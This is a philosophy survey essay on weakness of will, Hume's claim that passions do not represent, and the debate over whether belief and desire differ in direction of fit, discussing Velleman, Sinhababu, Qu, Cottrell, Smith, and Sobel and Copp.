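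### Weakness of will and the agent's part

David Velleman's objection applies even to ordinary actions. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he objects that the standard story leaves out the agent: reasons cause an intention and the intention causes bodily movements, but no person does anything. He imagines meeting an old friend to resolve a minor difference. The friend's remarks provoke him into increasingly sharp replies until they part in anger. He later realizes that old grievances had already produced an intention to end the friendship. His own desires and beliefs caused the break, but he could still say that his resentment was speaking, not he.

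The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the interest in such "full-blooded" agency to Harry Frankfurt, who asked what it is to act on a desire with which one identifies. Velleman's own solution was to add another motive, a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which plays the role that we attribute to the agent. He therefore accepted that states of mind can explain action, but thought that the usual list of states was too short.

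Sinhababu considers a similar objection, which he attributes to Kantians, and replies that an agent's desires are part of the agent, so when they cause an action, the agent causes it. Even a desire that conflicts with someone's considered decision is part of her, which is why it can leave her dissatisfied with the decision. He makes an exception for some purely compulsive behavior, which lacks the feelings that go with desire. By this test, the man in Velleman's example did end the friendship, since his resentment was full of feeling. This seems a reasonable answer to who ended it, but it does less to explain why the man might want to disown what he did.

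Sinhababu could best explain this by a desire about one's own motives, which he uses in his 2013 paper to explain how people can choose the reasons for which they act. An author may want to write a book both for the satisfaction of writing and for a kind of immortality. If she strongly desires not to write for immortality, that desire can hold back the second motive. But such a desire cannot strengthen the motive she prefers. In one example, an old king proposes to a poor woman who would love to marry him for his kindness. She knows that she would have turned down an equally kind commoner, so she can't marry the king for his kindness alone.

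T. M. Scanlon objects that a desire about one's motives is only one more desire, and asks what gives it authority over the others. Sinhababu answers that it needs only enough strength to prevail. That is enough to explain what a person will do, but someone who thinks a resentful man has lost control of himself will not be satisfied to hear that his resentment was stronger.

John Searle argued that weakness of will also shows the agent's role. A weak-willed person does one thing while judging that she should do another. Searle thought that theories like Davidson's tie action too closely to the states of mind that precede it to allow for this. He held that there is a gap between deliberating and forming an intention, and another between forming an intention and acting on it, and that the agent's free will determines what happens in those gaps. Since other options remain attractive, she sometimes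 takes one.

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, objects that this description applies equally to someone who changes her mind at the last moment. A weak-willed person still judges that she should stop, and this conflict needs explaining.

Sinhababu explains it with a theory on which desires do more than motivate. A desire also causes pleasure when we vividly imagine what we want or come to think it more likely, and displeasure when we imagine its absence or come to think it less likely. It draws our attention to things we associate with what we want, and vivid sights and images make it stronger. Positive desires bring delight or disappointment, while aversions, the other kind of desire, bring relief or anxiety.

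He applies the theory to a night when he was watching television at 2 a.m., although he wanted to attend a workshop in the morning and kept telling himself to go to bed. The program was vivid, unlike the workshop. He claims that vividness greatly increases the feelings a desire causes and substantially increases its power to motivate, but increases its control over attention much less. The calmer desire to attend the workshop therefore kept guiding his judgment while the desire to watch television controlled what he did. This would also explain why people so often give in to physical pleasures against their better judgment, but so rarely pass one up for something abstract when they judge that they should take the pleasure.

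In his 2018 summary, however, Sinhababu says that all the effects of a desire grow in proportion to vividness. If so, the television should also have captured his attention, and perhaps his judgment. Sinhababu now relies more on the claim that a judgment about what would be better is a belief, and so cannot motivate anyone by itself. Both versions explain why vivid temptations are hard to resist. They do not explain as easily why a woman who judges that she should answer a letter lets the days go by when she has nothing tempting to do instead. Sinhababu could say that she is averse to answering it, but he would need evidence other than the unanswered letter.

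The purely motivational account, on which a desire is just a disposition to act, is simpler than Sinhababu's. It explains quite well how people choose means to their ends, including why Jane would fetch the scissors, and why they work harder for something they want more or think more likely. It does badly when a desire has effects other than action. Sinhababu notes that a voter can no longer affect the outcome after the polls close, but if she still wants her candidate to win, she will study the early results and feel pleased or dismayed. Sinhababu's own aversion to being naked in public makes him get dressed each morning without any particular feeling, which a disposition to act can explain. The aversion also makes him uncomfortable when he vividly imagines being naked in public, though he then has nothing to do about it, and a disposition to act does not explain this discomfort.

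The simpler account also leaves out the difference between wanting to do something and feeling that one has to. Searle criticized Davidson for blurring this difference by counting a sense of obligation as a pro attitude. Sinhababu considers a teacher who has promised to return some papers by morning and hears about a party. The party excites him, while the thought of facing his students without their papers makes him anxious. If his desires to go to the party and to return the papers were only dispositions to act, they would differ in what they move him to do, but we could not explain why they feel different. Sinhababu's distinction between positive desires and aversions explains why they do.

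The feelings that go with desire can also be evidence of a desire that has not yet led to any action. Stephen Darwall describes Roberta, a student with a sheltered upbringing, who sees a film about the suffering of textile workers and decides to help promote a boycott. He argues that she need not have had any earlier desire to relieve suffering. She had done nothing about it before the film, so on a purely motivational account of desire, we have little reason to disagree. Sinhababu replies that her shock and dismay are what we would expect if she had always been averse to suffering but had not known how much of it there was. He adds that this is the simpler explanation, because everyone already accepts that desires motivate people who are hungry or thirsty. But someone who had only just come to see the workers' suffering as terrible would be shocked too, so Roberta's shock does not show which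 explanation is right.

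## Hume's argument that passions do not represent

Darwall and Sinhababu disagree about whether Roberta's new belief could have moved her to act without help from a desire she already had. Hume took up a more general version of this question in section 2.3.3 of the *Treatise*, where he set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion in directing what we do. His first argument is about what reasoning can do. His second, a single paragraph on the nature of passions, contains his claim that they represent nothing.

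### Impressions, ideas and copies

Hume sorts everything that comes before the mind into impressions and ideas. Qu and Radcliffe, in *David Hume*, explain this as roughly the difference between feeling and thinking. A woman who burns her hand has an impression of pain. When she remembers the burn a week later, she has an idea of pain, which resembles the impression but has less of what Hume calls force or vivacity.

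Passions are impressions too. They arise in response to something we have already felt or thought, so Hume calls them impressions of reflection. If a man imagines falling from a cliff and gets frightened, his thought of the fall is an idea and his fear is an impression.

Hume also holds that every simple idea, one we cannot divide into others, is a copy of a simple impression. Scholars usually take this to mean that the impression causes the idea and the idea closely resembles it. Hume adds that ideas represent the impressions they copy, and his second argument relies on this link between copying and representing.

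### Why reason alone moves nobody

Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning. In demonstration we compare ideas, as in mathematics, while in probable reasoning we infer from experience what causes what. He thinks demonstration affects our actions only by helping us judge causes and effects. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt.

On Hume's view, probable reasoning is more closely connected to action, but it only directs impulses that it does not produce. When we expect pain or pleasure from something, we feel averse or drawn to it, and this feeling spreads to whatever we believe to be its causes and effects. The woman who met the loose dog wanted to keep away from it, and she came to want to cross the road when she saw that crossing would keep her away. She would have done something else if she had reasoned differently, but knowing how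 to avoid the dog would not have moved her to act if she had not cared whether it reached her.

Hume derives his second thesis from the first. He says that only an opposing impulse can hold back a passion, and that reason cannot produce one on its own. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

People seem to feel a struggle between reason and passion, as when someone on a diet turns down a cake. Hume explains this by saying that some passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. In the 2026 chapter *Hume’s Geography of Feeling in A Treatise of Human Nature*, Garrett explains why Hume can count such calm states as passions. Hume classifies a feeling by its kind, so a calm desire is still a passion because desires usually agitate the mind. The dieter may therefore have two passions,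 a strong desire for cake and a calm desire to stay healthy.

Scholars disagree about whether this first argument applies to beliefs or only to reasoning. Qu and Radcliffe report that, on the traditional reading, Hume means that beliefs alone cannot motivate because reasoning produces them. This reading gave rise to the modern Humean theory of motivation, on which action always needs a desire as well as a belief. Critics of the traditional reading point out that Hume traces passions to the *prospect* of pain or pleasure, which looks like a belief. In *Hume on representation, reason and motivation*, Cohon and Owen (1997) argue that he took at least some beliefs to motivate. If so, Hume could allow that Roberta's new belief about the textile workers gave her a desire she had never had. Radcliffe replies that a belief about pleasure can help a motive to form without supplying any of its force.

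Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, finds a more basic weakness in the argument. Someone who believes in practical reasoning, which ends in a new desire or intention, will say that it is a third kind of reasoning. Hume lists only two kinds and does not explain why he leaves this one out.

### The argument from copying

Hume offers his second argument to confirm the first. It has two stated premises:

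1. To be contrary to truth or reason is to be an idea that, considered as a copy, disagrees with the object it represents.
2. A passion is not a copy of anything.
3. Therefore, no passion can be contrary to truth or reason.

The first premise is an account of error. Suppose a man believes that his friend told a secret. On Hume's theory, his belief consists of lively ideas. If the friend kept the secret, these ideas fail to match what happened, much as a portrait can fail to match its sitter.

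Hume expresses the second premise by calling a passion an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything. When a man is angry, his anger is a condition he is in, like being sick or more than five feet tall, and such a condition can't be mistaken, even if it is inconvenient.

Hume argues that passions do not represent because they are not copies, but this argument also needs the premise that only copies represent. That premise is part of what Cottrell calls the Copy Theory of Representation, which says that a simple perception represents if and only if it is a copy, and that it represents only what it is a copy of. Cohon and Owen attribute this theory to Hume and conclude that, for him, no impressions represent anything, including passions.

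Some evidence counts against this interpretation. Hume writes elsewhere of a "compound impression, which represents extension", although he claims not to know what ultimately causes the impressions of the senses and so cannot know whether they resemble their causes. Cottrell also describes a difficulty about general ideas, which is that two ideas may be copies of the same blue dot, yet one can come to stand for all blue things and the other for all points, depending on the words we associate with them. Still, Hume's argument in the paragraph about passions seems to require the claim that only copies represent.

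Millgram asks why anyone not already convinced should accept that passions represent nothing. Emotions seem to respond to the world and also to move us, so why couldn't a state do both? He explains Hume's confidence by saying that Hume thought of contents as something like mental pictures, which represent by resembling. A picture of a golden mountain might belong to a daydream, a belief or a desire, and nothing in the picture could show which. Writing "belief" across the sky would just make it a picture of a mountain with writing above it. Hume distinguishes beliefs from daydreams by their vivacity, which, like the brightness of a picture, can only go up or down.

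Desire has no good place on that scale. If it came between daydreams and beliefs, someone whose desire for the mountain grew strong enough would come to believe that the mountain was there. So Hume's theory of content gave him a reason not to treat desires as pictures of what we want, but that reason doesn't apply to people who think content works in some other way.

### When we may call a passion unreasonable

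Hume allows two senses in which we call fears and wants unreasonable. First, a passion may rest on a false supposition, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist. Second, a person acting on a passion may choose means that won't achieve her end, because she is wrong about causes and effects. In both cases, he says, only the judgment is strictly unreasonable.

Hume states the first sense in terms of objects that do not exist, but his own example extends it to mistakes about what an existing object is like. He wants a piece of fruit because he thinks it will taste excellent, and the longing stops when someone convinces him that it won't.

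If neither kind of mistake is present, a passion cannot be judged reasonable or unreasonable. Hume therefore holds that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to want a lesser good more than one he admits to be greater. He isn't recommending these preferences, and his theory still allows moral criticism of them, since he bases moral judgment on feeling.

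Millgram denies that Hume leaves reason the practical task of telling us which means we must take to our ends, though many philosophers think he does. Suppose a man wants a persimmon, knows that there is one on top of the refrigerator and wants nothing that conflicts with fetching it, but feels no inclination to get up. On Millgram's reading, Hume would say that the man is unusual but not irrational, because he has made no false judgment. Most people come to desire the means to what they want, but that is a fact about human psychology. This reading seems to follow from the argument from copying, because if a passion can't be contrary to reason, the absence of one can't be either.

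In *Hume's Metaethics*, Adrian Piper argues that Hume's concession about false suppositions undoes his conclusion. In her view, we cannot tell grief from fear by a knotted stomach and a fast heartbeat, and we need to know what the person is grieving over or afraid of. She infers that a passion always includes a representation of its object or comes with one. Since we can be wrong about the object, she concludes, passions can be contrary to reason.

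Hume has already answered Piper's objection for the case where the representation only accompanies the passion. In that case, he says, the mistake is in the representation. The objection succeeds only if the representation is part of the passion, which depends on how a passion gets its object.

### How a passion gets its object

In the rest of Book 2, Hume repeatedly says that passions have objects. Suppose a woman owns a beautiful painting. It pleases her and, because it is hers, it makes her think of herself. Hume holds that this pleasure and this thought together produce a second pleasure, pride, which keeps her attention on herself. The painting causes her pride, but the object of her pride is herself. The object of love is another person, and someone may fear for a friend's life. Yet Hume says in the paragraph in 2.3.3 that an angry man has "no more a reference to any other object" than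 a sick one.

Several scholars have treated Hume's argument that passions do not represent as a blunder. Qu collects their verdicts in *The Simple Duality*. Annette Baier called the argument "one very silly paragraph", Terence Penelhum called it a "wildly implausible denial" that passions are about things, and Robert Fogelin called it a "disaster".

Qu defends a more charitable reading, which Rachel Cohon and others also support. On this reading, Hume denies that passions represent but not that they have objects. His argument requires only that passions are not copies, and he would contradict the rest of Book 2 if he also denied that anger is directed at anyone. Cohon takes "reference" here to mean standing for something as an idea stands for what it copies. Qu admits that the sentence about anger is awkward on this reading. Hume's comparisons make it more awkward, since being five feet tall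 is not directed at anything. But it seems more likely that he chose his comparisons badly than that he overlooked what he had said in most of Book 2. Cottrell thinks that one of them, thirst, is a poor choice because thirst arguably does refer to something to drink.

Readers who accept this much still disagree about where the directedness comes from. The most common answer is that it comes from an idea. Garrett says that passions are directed at their objects by means of an associated idea, which is a separate perception, and Cohon and Owen hold much the same view. Amy Schmitter puts more weight on how pride draws our attention to the idea of ourselves. Cottrell combines the two approaches, holding that fear gets its object from the idea that causes it, and pride from the idea it brings about. Cottrell (2018), in *Hume on mental representation and intentionality*, argues that this suits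 Hume's wider aim of explaining how mental states are about things in terms of relations that also hold outside minds, such as causation.

These accounts explain how Hume could say both that a man is angry *at his friend* and that his anger does not represent anything. He is angry at his friend because a thought of the friend produced the anger, but the anger taken by itself is only a feeling.

Qu thinks that some passions have their objects intrinsically, and he gives three reasons based on what Hume says about pride and its opposite, humility. The first is that Hume calls it "absolutely impossible" for pride to have any object but the self. If pride were directed at the self only through a causal link to an idea, the link could have been different. Donald Davidson suggested avoiding this problem by defining pride partly by its causes and effects, so that a feeling without the link would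 not count as pride. Qu replies that Hume thought pride indefinable. Garrett suggested to him that the link is so familiar that it seems necessary. Qu answers that we are equally used to the sun rising, but can easily conceive of it not rising.

Qu's second reason, which he considers the most serious, is that Hume calls pride's direction toward the self an "original" quality. Qu takes this to mean that no more general principle explains it, whereas the borrowed accounts explain it by the principles that link one perception to another. His third reason is that Hume lists this direction, along with the feeling of pride, among the qualities he finds *in* the passion.

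A defender of the borrowed accounts can fairly answer the second reason. Even if pride gets its object by causing an idea, we can still ask why it causes an idea of oneself rather than of the weather, and this may be what Hume declined to explain. The third reason depends on a single phrase. The first is harder to answer, although Qu grants that Hume sometimes uses "absolute impossibility" to mean causal impossibility.

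Qu's own account also faces a difficulty. Hume says that passions are simple and that we can separate any two things we can distinguish, so it is hard to see how one passion can have both a feeling and a direction. Qu answers that the direction is an aspect of the feeling, just as the colour and shape of a white globe are aspects of one thing. Schmitter calls this view of directedness "a sizzling arrow of feeling". The view implies that anger at one person must feel different from anger at another. That is plausible if the two people are a child and a rival, but much less plausible if they are identical twins, because the angry man may need to find out which twin borrowed the car before he knows whom he is angry with.

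As Qu describes it, Weller's *The Myth of Original Existence* (2002) interprets Hume's paragraph as denying only that passions *assert* anything. Many readers take the argument to be that passions contain no ideas and so have nothing in them that could conflict with a belief, but Weller points out that Hume never says they contain no ideas. A man who hopes for rain has rain in mind, but his hope does not assert that rain is coming. This would answer Piper, because even if the hope included an idea of rain, the hope would not be mistaken on a dry day. Of all these readings, Weller's is closest to what many philosophers now think about desire. It has more trouble as an interpretation of Hume, because Hume's paragraph is about copies and does not mention assertion, and because Weller has to say that only the *feel* of a passion is simple, which Qu finds strained.

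Donald Ainslie questions whether a passion is an item in the mind at all. In *The Passions of David Hume*, he describes passions as mental "actions" that colour our experience of objects. On his view, an angry man thinks of his friend angrily, rather than having anger in his mind as a separate item from the thought. Anger would then have no content of its own, but would always accompany an experience of something else. According to Cottrell, Ainslie reads Hume as holding that an impression of sight has both an image and an act of being aware of it, while a passion has no image.

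### Passions caught from other people

Whichever of these accounts is right, Hume's argument requires that passions are not copies. But Cottrell argues that Hume's own theory of sympathy implies that some of them are.

Hume uses "sympathy" to mean the process by which we catch other people's feelings. Suppose Tom sees his sister crying. Her tears give him an idea of sadness, which is a copy of sadness he felt in the past. Because she is closely related to him, this idea is linked to his very lively awareness of himself. Some of that liveliness passes to the idea, which Hume says is then "converted" into sadness that Tom himself feels.

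Conversion could mean that the idea *becomes* the sadness or that the sadness *replaces* the idea. If the idea becomes the sadness, then a copy has only grown livelier. Cottrell argues that growing livelier cannot stop it from being a copy, because beliefs also gain liveliness. When someone who has always seen one kind of event follow another sees the first and expects the second, what she sees enlivens an idea copied from past experience. Her belief still represents, so on the copy theory it must still be a copy. If the sadness replaces the idea, then the idea causes the sadness and closely resembles it, which is what copying is supposed to be. In either case Tom's sadness is a copy, so according to the copy theory it should represent something, but Hume says that no passion does.

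David Landy suggested to Cottrell that the causal chain in sympathy might be deviant, like that of the climber whose nerves loosened his grip, and so not count as copying. Cottrell considers two features that might make it deviant. First, sympathy involves three perceptions (the idea, the awareness of oneself and the passion), but so does causal reasoning. Second, the sympathetic passion gains liveliness, whereas copies normally lose it, but Cottrell sees no reason why a copy could not be livelier than its original.

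A defender could insist that a copy must be fainter than its original. This would help if the sadness replaces the idea, since the sadness is livelier than the idea. But if the idea becomes the sadness, the original is Tom's past sadness, and his present sadness may well be fainter than that, so the requirement would not help. The objection therefore looks sound, at least against the copy theory as scholars usually state it.

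Cottrell argues that Ainslie's interpretation faces the same problem. If the idea that begins the process has no image, the interpretation conflicts with Hume's claim that ideas always represent. If the idea has an image and becomes a passion, Ainslie must explain how becoming livelier could destroy the image. If the idea has an image and is replaced by a passion without one, he must explain why the passion is not a copy of the idea, even though the idea causes and resembles it.

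A defender of the copy theory might give up the paragraph about passions instead, as Baier would gladly have done. But Cottrell notes that this paragraph is the main evidence that Hume thought *only* copies represent, so without it there is less reason to attribute the theory to him.

The objection from sympathy weakens Hume's argument more than his conclusion. If Tom's sadness is a copy, then by the copy theory it represents an earlier sadness, but it does not represent his sister's loss as bad. Sympathy therefore does not help to show that emotions represent the value of things.

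### What Hume later left out

Hume reworked Book 2 as *A Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), which omits more than 85 percent of the original, according to Qu and Radcliffe. It leaves out the description of passions as original existences and the argument from copying built on it. Cottrell finds a compressed version of the first argument, about what reason can do, in the *Dissertation*, but Qu and Radcliffe list that argument among the cuts. The argument from copying is also missing from *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume no longer tries to explain there how sympathy works, which removes the conflict over sympathetic passions.

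Hume asked readers to take only these later works as containing his philosophical opinions. Cottrell finds no clear evidence that the mature Hume held the copy theory. This doesn't show that Hume had come to think passions represent. He left most of the Treatise out of the later works, so the absence of one paragraph is weak evidence that he had rejected its argument.

Amyas Merivale has argued for a larger change. As Cottrell reports Merivale's view, pride and love in the *Dissertation* are combinations of a feeling and an idea of the object, rather than simple feelings as before. If Merivale is right, Hume came to accept, as Piper does, that a representation can be part of a passion. Garrett doubts that Hume changed his approach to defining the passions between the two works.

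### The argument without copying

Few philosophers today think that a state must be a copy of something in order to represent it. The sentence "It is raining" does not resemble rain. We can restate Hume's argument using representation in the strict sense:

1. A state can be contrary to reason only if it presents something as being so, and can therefore be inaccurate.
2. A passion does not present anything as being so.
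3. Therefore, no passion can be contrary to reason.

This argument is still valid, and its first premise does not depend on Hume's theory of ideas. But Bratman's work on plans gives a reason to doubt that premise, since someone with plans that he knows to be incompatible is irrational even if he has no false beliefs. Perhaps passions can conflict with reason in a similar way, without being inaccurate. Hume could avoid this objection by settling for the weaker conclusion that a passion is never contrary to reason *by being false*.

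Without the copy theory, the second premise loses most of its support. Hume based it on the claim that a passion is an original existence, a condition that someone is really in. But a belief is also such a condition, and it represents. So the fact that anger is real and is not a copy does not show whether it presents the friend as having done wrong.

The remaining evidence comes from particular cases and is stronger for some passions than for others. A wish for rain is not inaccurate on a dry day, so it does not present rain as falling, though it might still present rain as good. If someone is angry at an innocent friend, Hume has to attribute the whole mistake to a belief about what the friend did. That may be correct, but this claim about anger needs its own defence.

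The first argument is not affected, because it includes no claim about representation. Someone could accept it and still hold that a fear of dogs represents dogs as dangerous. A person might then recognize through reasoning that her fear is mistaken but still cross the road to avoid a dog, because reason has no motivating force of its own.

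## How belief and desire differ in direction of fit

Philosophers who side with Hume about the passions no longer base their case on copying. According to Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, the most influential modern version of his claim is that desires and beliefs differ in "direction of fit". A belief should match the world, whereas the world should match a desire.

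The idea comes from an example in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the word on his list. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and he can correct it by changing the word.

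Mark Platts stated the contrast for belief and desire in 1979, in a passage that many later writers repeat, including Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*. Beliefs aim at being true, Platts wrote, and falsity is "a decisive failing in a belief", so false beliefs should go. Desires aim at being realised. If what someone wants has not come about, that is not a failing in her desire or a reason to drop it. Instead "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". (Platts was setting out this view, not endorsing it.)

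This version of the claim does not depend on a theory of how mental states get their contents. A modern follower of Hume can accept that a wish for rain includes a thought of rain and still deny that the wish presents rain as actually falling.

Anscombe's shopping list fits intention better than desire, however. The list expresses an intention, or an order if the man's wife wrote it. A shopper who brings home the wrong thing has failed at something, whereas someone who wishes for rain through a dry summer has not. This may be why Platts needed the word "crudely". Nobody thinks that the world should change to fit a desire to murder someone, so a defender of the two directions of fit has to explain the "should" or do without it.

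### Smith's account and his argument

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), and again in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith explained direction of fit by what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p tends to endure in the same circumstances, and it disposes the person to bring it about that p. For example, a woman who believes that a dog is tied up will stop believing it when she sees the dog trotting towards her. If she wants the dog to be tied up, she will still want this when she sees it loose, and she may go to look for the dog's owner.

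Smith used this account to defend the Humean theory of motivation. In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Smith (2023) states the theory, in effect, as the claim that someone has a motive for an action if and only if she has a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Humeans add that the desire and the belief are distinct, so someone could have either without the other. In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law calls this view "pretty standard" and reports that Smith described it as a dogma.

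Smith's argument for the theory runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have p as a goal is to be in a state that tends to endure when one perceives that not-p, and that disposes one to bring it about that p.
3. A state of this kind has the direction of fit of a desire. It cannot be a belief that p, because such a belief would tend to lapse.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

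If the argument works, we don't have to search for a desire behind each action. When the grieving widower rolls in his wife's clothes, he has a desire because he has a goal. But if he has no goal, as Döring's remarks about grief suggest, he is an exception to step 1. Smith would reply, as he did to Hursthouse, that rolling in the clothes is itself the goal.

Critics have also objected that reasons are considerations, not states of mind. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, concedes that considerations do motivate in a sense. When he helps someone in need, he attends to her need, while his desire and belief stay in the background. But her need moves him only because he has that desire and belief. He adds that agents who cannot deliberate have no considerations in mind, so we still need desires and beliefs to explain what they do.

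The argument's conclusion also leaves open where the desire came from. Smith thinks that when argument changes people's minds about what is desirable, their desires tend to change too. Sinhababu defends a stronger theory, on which the only mental states action requires are a desire and a means-end belief, and reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from another desire. On Smith's version, Roberta could have reasoned from what the film taught her to a wholly new desire to help the textile workers. Sinhababu has to say that her reasoning started from a desire she already had.

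Many opponents of Hume care most about this difference. They can grant that a desire is present whenever someone acts but insist that a belief sometimes produces it. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, a reply to Smith's first paper, Philip Pettit complained that Smith had neither highlighted the central issue between the two sides nor settled it.

### The action-based theory of desire

Steps 2 and 3 rely on an action-based theory of desire, on which to desire p is to be disposed to bring p about. In its simplest form, the theory counts too many states as desires. Dennis Stampe gives the example of a tennis player whose belief that he is going to double-fault disposes him to do so. The simple theory counts this belief as a desire, even though he doesn't want to double-fault.

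The usual repair adds beliefs about means, so that someone who desires p is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring p about. The tennis player has no such disposition. He would not shut his eyes to serve, even though he knows that doing so would make a double fault more likely. The repair seems to work, but it implies that a state's tendency to make the world match its content is not enough to make it a desire.

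The theory also seems to leave out some desires, since people want things that no action of theirs could bring about. Smith replied in 1994 that a desire for p would also show in a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery with p as the prize. Sobel and Copp answer with a football fan, Sue, who wants the San Francisco 49ers to win. She wants them to beat their opponents in a real contest, so a win awarded by lottery would not give her what she wants.

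A defender might do better to drop the lottery and ask what Sue would do if she thought that something, such as cheering louder, would help her team win fairly. This works for Sue's desire but is less convincing for a man who wants never to have been born. We would have to ask what he would do if he believed he could change the past, and his present feelings are much better evidence of his desire than any answer to that question.

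Hopes and wishes raise a related difficulty, because they seem to have the same direction of fit as desires. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) report that Smith was willing to restate the Humean theory using Davidson's term "pro attitude", which covers all three. The danger, according to the notes, is that if whatever gets someone to act counts as a pro attitude, then of course she has one whenever she acts, and the theory no longer excludes anything its opponents believe.

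Steven Swartzer discusses two patients with clinical depression who said they wanted to do certain things but had no motivation to do them. If their reports are accurate, a desire can exist without the disposition that Smith took to be essential to it. A Humean can reply that the patients have some motivation but it is too weak for them to notice. That may be true, since people are often wrong about the strength of their own motives. But if a Humean gives this reply to every such case, no one's testimony could refute the theory. The Humean needs independent evidence of the weak motivation, perhaps that the patients do act when someone makes the action very easy.

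In his 2024 article, Smith describes desire in a way that fits these patients better. The dispositions that make up an intrinsic desire (a desire for something for its own sake) now include a disposition to feel pleased when one imagines having it. He says that coherence requires anyone with this disposition to be disposed to act as well. But people can be incoherent, so a depressed person might have the feelings that belong to a desire without the motivation.

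### What counts as a perception

Smith's account of belief depends on the phrase "a perception with the content that not-p", and Sobel and Copp argue that no reading of it works. We would not normally say that someone perceives that the road is wet unless she believes it is. If perception involves belief in this way, Smith has used belief to explain what belief is. But if a perception is only an appearance, his account is false, because an experienced driver on a hot day can see what look like puddles ahead and have no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

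They also consider ways Smith could revise his account. He could require that the person take the perception as evidence that not-p, but taking something as evidence is itself a belief. Or he could require only a state of any kind with the content that not-p, and call the original state a belief if the new one removes it. Then intentions would pass the test for belief, since a new desire not to visit Paris tends to remove an intention to go there. Some desires would pass too, since a woman who becomes content with never having seen Paris may stop wanting to see it.

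How much the circularity matters depends on what Smith was trying to do. Lloyd Humberstone did not think it a problem, because he did not take Smith to be offering an analysis of belief. Sobel and Copp reply that Smith does set out to say what a desire is. Philosophers also commonly define several mental states together, by their relations to one another and to behaviour, and a definition of desire given in this way may mention belief. Smith could accept such a definition, but it would have to include much more than his two tendencies.

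Sobel and Copp's other examples show why. Fred is sure that it will not rain, and he stays just as sure when he sees enormous black clouds approaching and admits that it looks like rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance to the contrary could make him doubt it. Both states are obviously beliefs, yet neither tends to lapse when Smith's account implies that it should. Sue, by contrast, changes teams often and stops wanting the 49ers to win when they start losing. Her state lapses as a belief would, but it is clearly a desire while it lasts.

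Smith might reply that he was describing what beliefs and desires normally do, and that Fred and Sue are unusual. This is a fair reply about Fred, whose other beliefs presumably change when he looks out of the window. It doesn't help with Jim, because it isn't unusual to be unshakeably sure of simple arithmetic. Jim's state is a belief because he uses it in reasoning, for instance when he checks a bill. In a footnote to his book, Smith accepted that belief and desire each involve many dispositions. Sobel and Copp agree, and think that an account that includes these dispositions might succeed. But the two tendencies that Smith identified with direction of fit would then be only a small part of what distinguishes belief from desire.

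### Intentions, reasons and inferences

Humberstone tried to explain direction of fit by appealing to people's intentions about their own attitudes instead of Smith's tendencies. On his view, someone who believes that p also intends not to believe p if p is false, while someone who wants p intends that p come about, given that she wants it. The account of desire fails for a smoker who regards his craving as an affliction and has no intention of satisfying it. Intentions also have the same direction of fit as desires, so the account assumes part of what it should explain.

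Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, rejects both Smith's and Humberstone's accounts and explains the difference by what a person has reason to do. According to Gregory's definition, quoted by Paar (2025) in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, a state with the content p is a desire that p if, when p is not the case, the state gives the person a "subjective reason" to make it the case. A subjective reason is roughly a reason from her own point of view. This clarifies Platts's "should", because a murderer may have such a reason even though the murder ought not to happen.

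Before Gregory wrote, Sobel and Copp had raised two objections to explaining direction of fit by norms. One is to the proposal that a belief is proper only if it is true, while a desire may be proper even if it is not satisfied. Anyone who says this already assumes that beliefs can be true while desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference to be explained. Gregory's definition of desire avoids this objection because it doesn't mention truth.

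The other objection is that normative accounts get the explanation backwards. Sobel and Copp think that a state is subject to certain norms *because* it is a belief or a desire, much as a murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing. This has some force against Gregory. If a thirsty woman has a reason to go to the kitchen because she wants a drink, it is natural to think that the desire comes before the reason. The objection is not decisive, since the obligation a promise creates may be part of what makes it a promise. But Gregory also has to say that Davidson's man with a yen to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, and many people would deny that.

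Archer proposes that beliefs behave in inferences like statements, and desires like commands. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away", it follows that Professor Smith is away. If we replace the first sentence with the command "Shut the office door!", the conclusion no longer follows, because a person can give that command while the door is open.

Two states, assuming and fantasising, fit badly with Platts's contrast between belief and desire. Someone who assumes that p for the sake of argument, or fantasises that p, is in a state about how things are, but she need not give it up if p is false. For example, a man who pretends to be Harry Potter at a convention has made no mistake. Archer concludes that direction of fit is distinct from aiming at truth. He groups assuming and fantasising with belief, since people can draw valid conclusions from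 what they assume or pretend.

Archer describes the difference in inference correctly, and his account applies to Jim's arithmetic as easily as to beliefs about the weather. But on his account, direction of fit does not mark off the states that can misrepresent. The fantasy has the same direction of fit as a belief, and Archer holds that it is not incorrect when its content is false.

### Whether there are two symmetrical directions

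Kim Frost argued in 2014 that there is no single relation to the world that runs one way for belief and the opposite way for desire, although talk of two *directions* suggests one. A false belief is defective just because it is false, but no comparable rule holds when the world fails to match a desire, unless we add qualifications about which desires are worth satisfying. Frost also questions the picture of a mind on one side and an external world on the other. A person who wants to be less shy, for example, wants a change in her own mind.

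The history of Timothy Williamson's views supports this doubt. According to Miracchi and Carter's *Refitting the Mirrors*, Williamson held in 2000 that desire mirrors belief just as action mirrors knowledge. By 2017 he had replaced desire with intention, because practical reasoning starts from desires, among other things, and ends in an intention. This brings the comparison closer to Anscombe's shopper. Miracchi and Carter reject the mirror comparison altogether. They argue that many attitudes and purposeful activities have to answer to the world as well as change it, and that knowledge and action are alike in being successful attempts at something.

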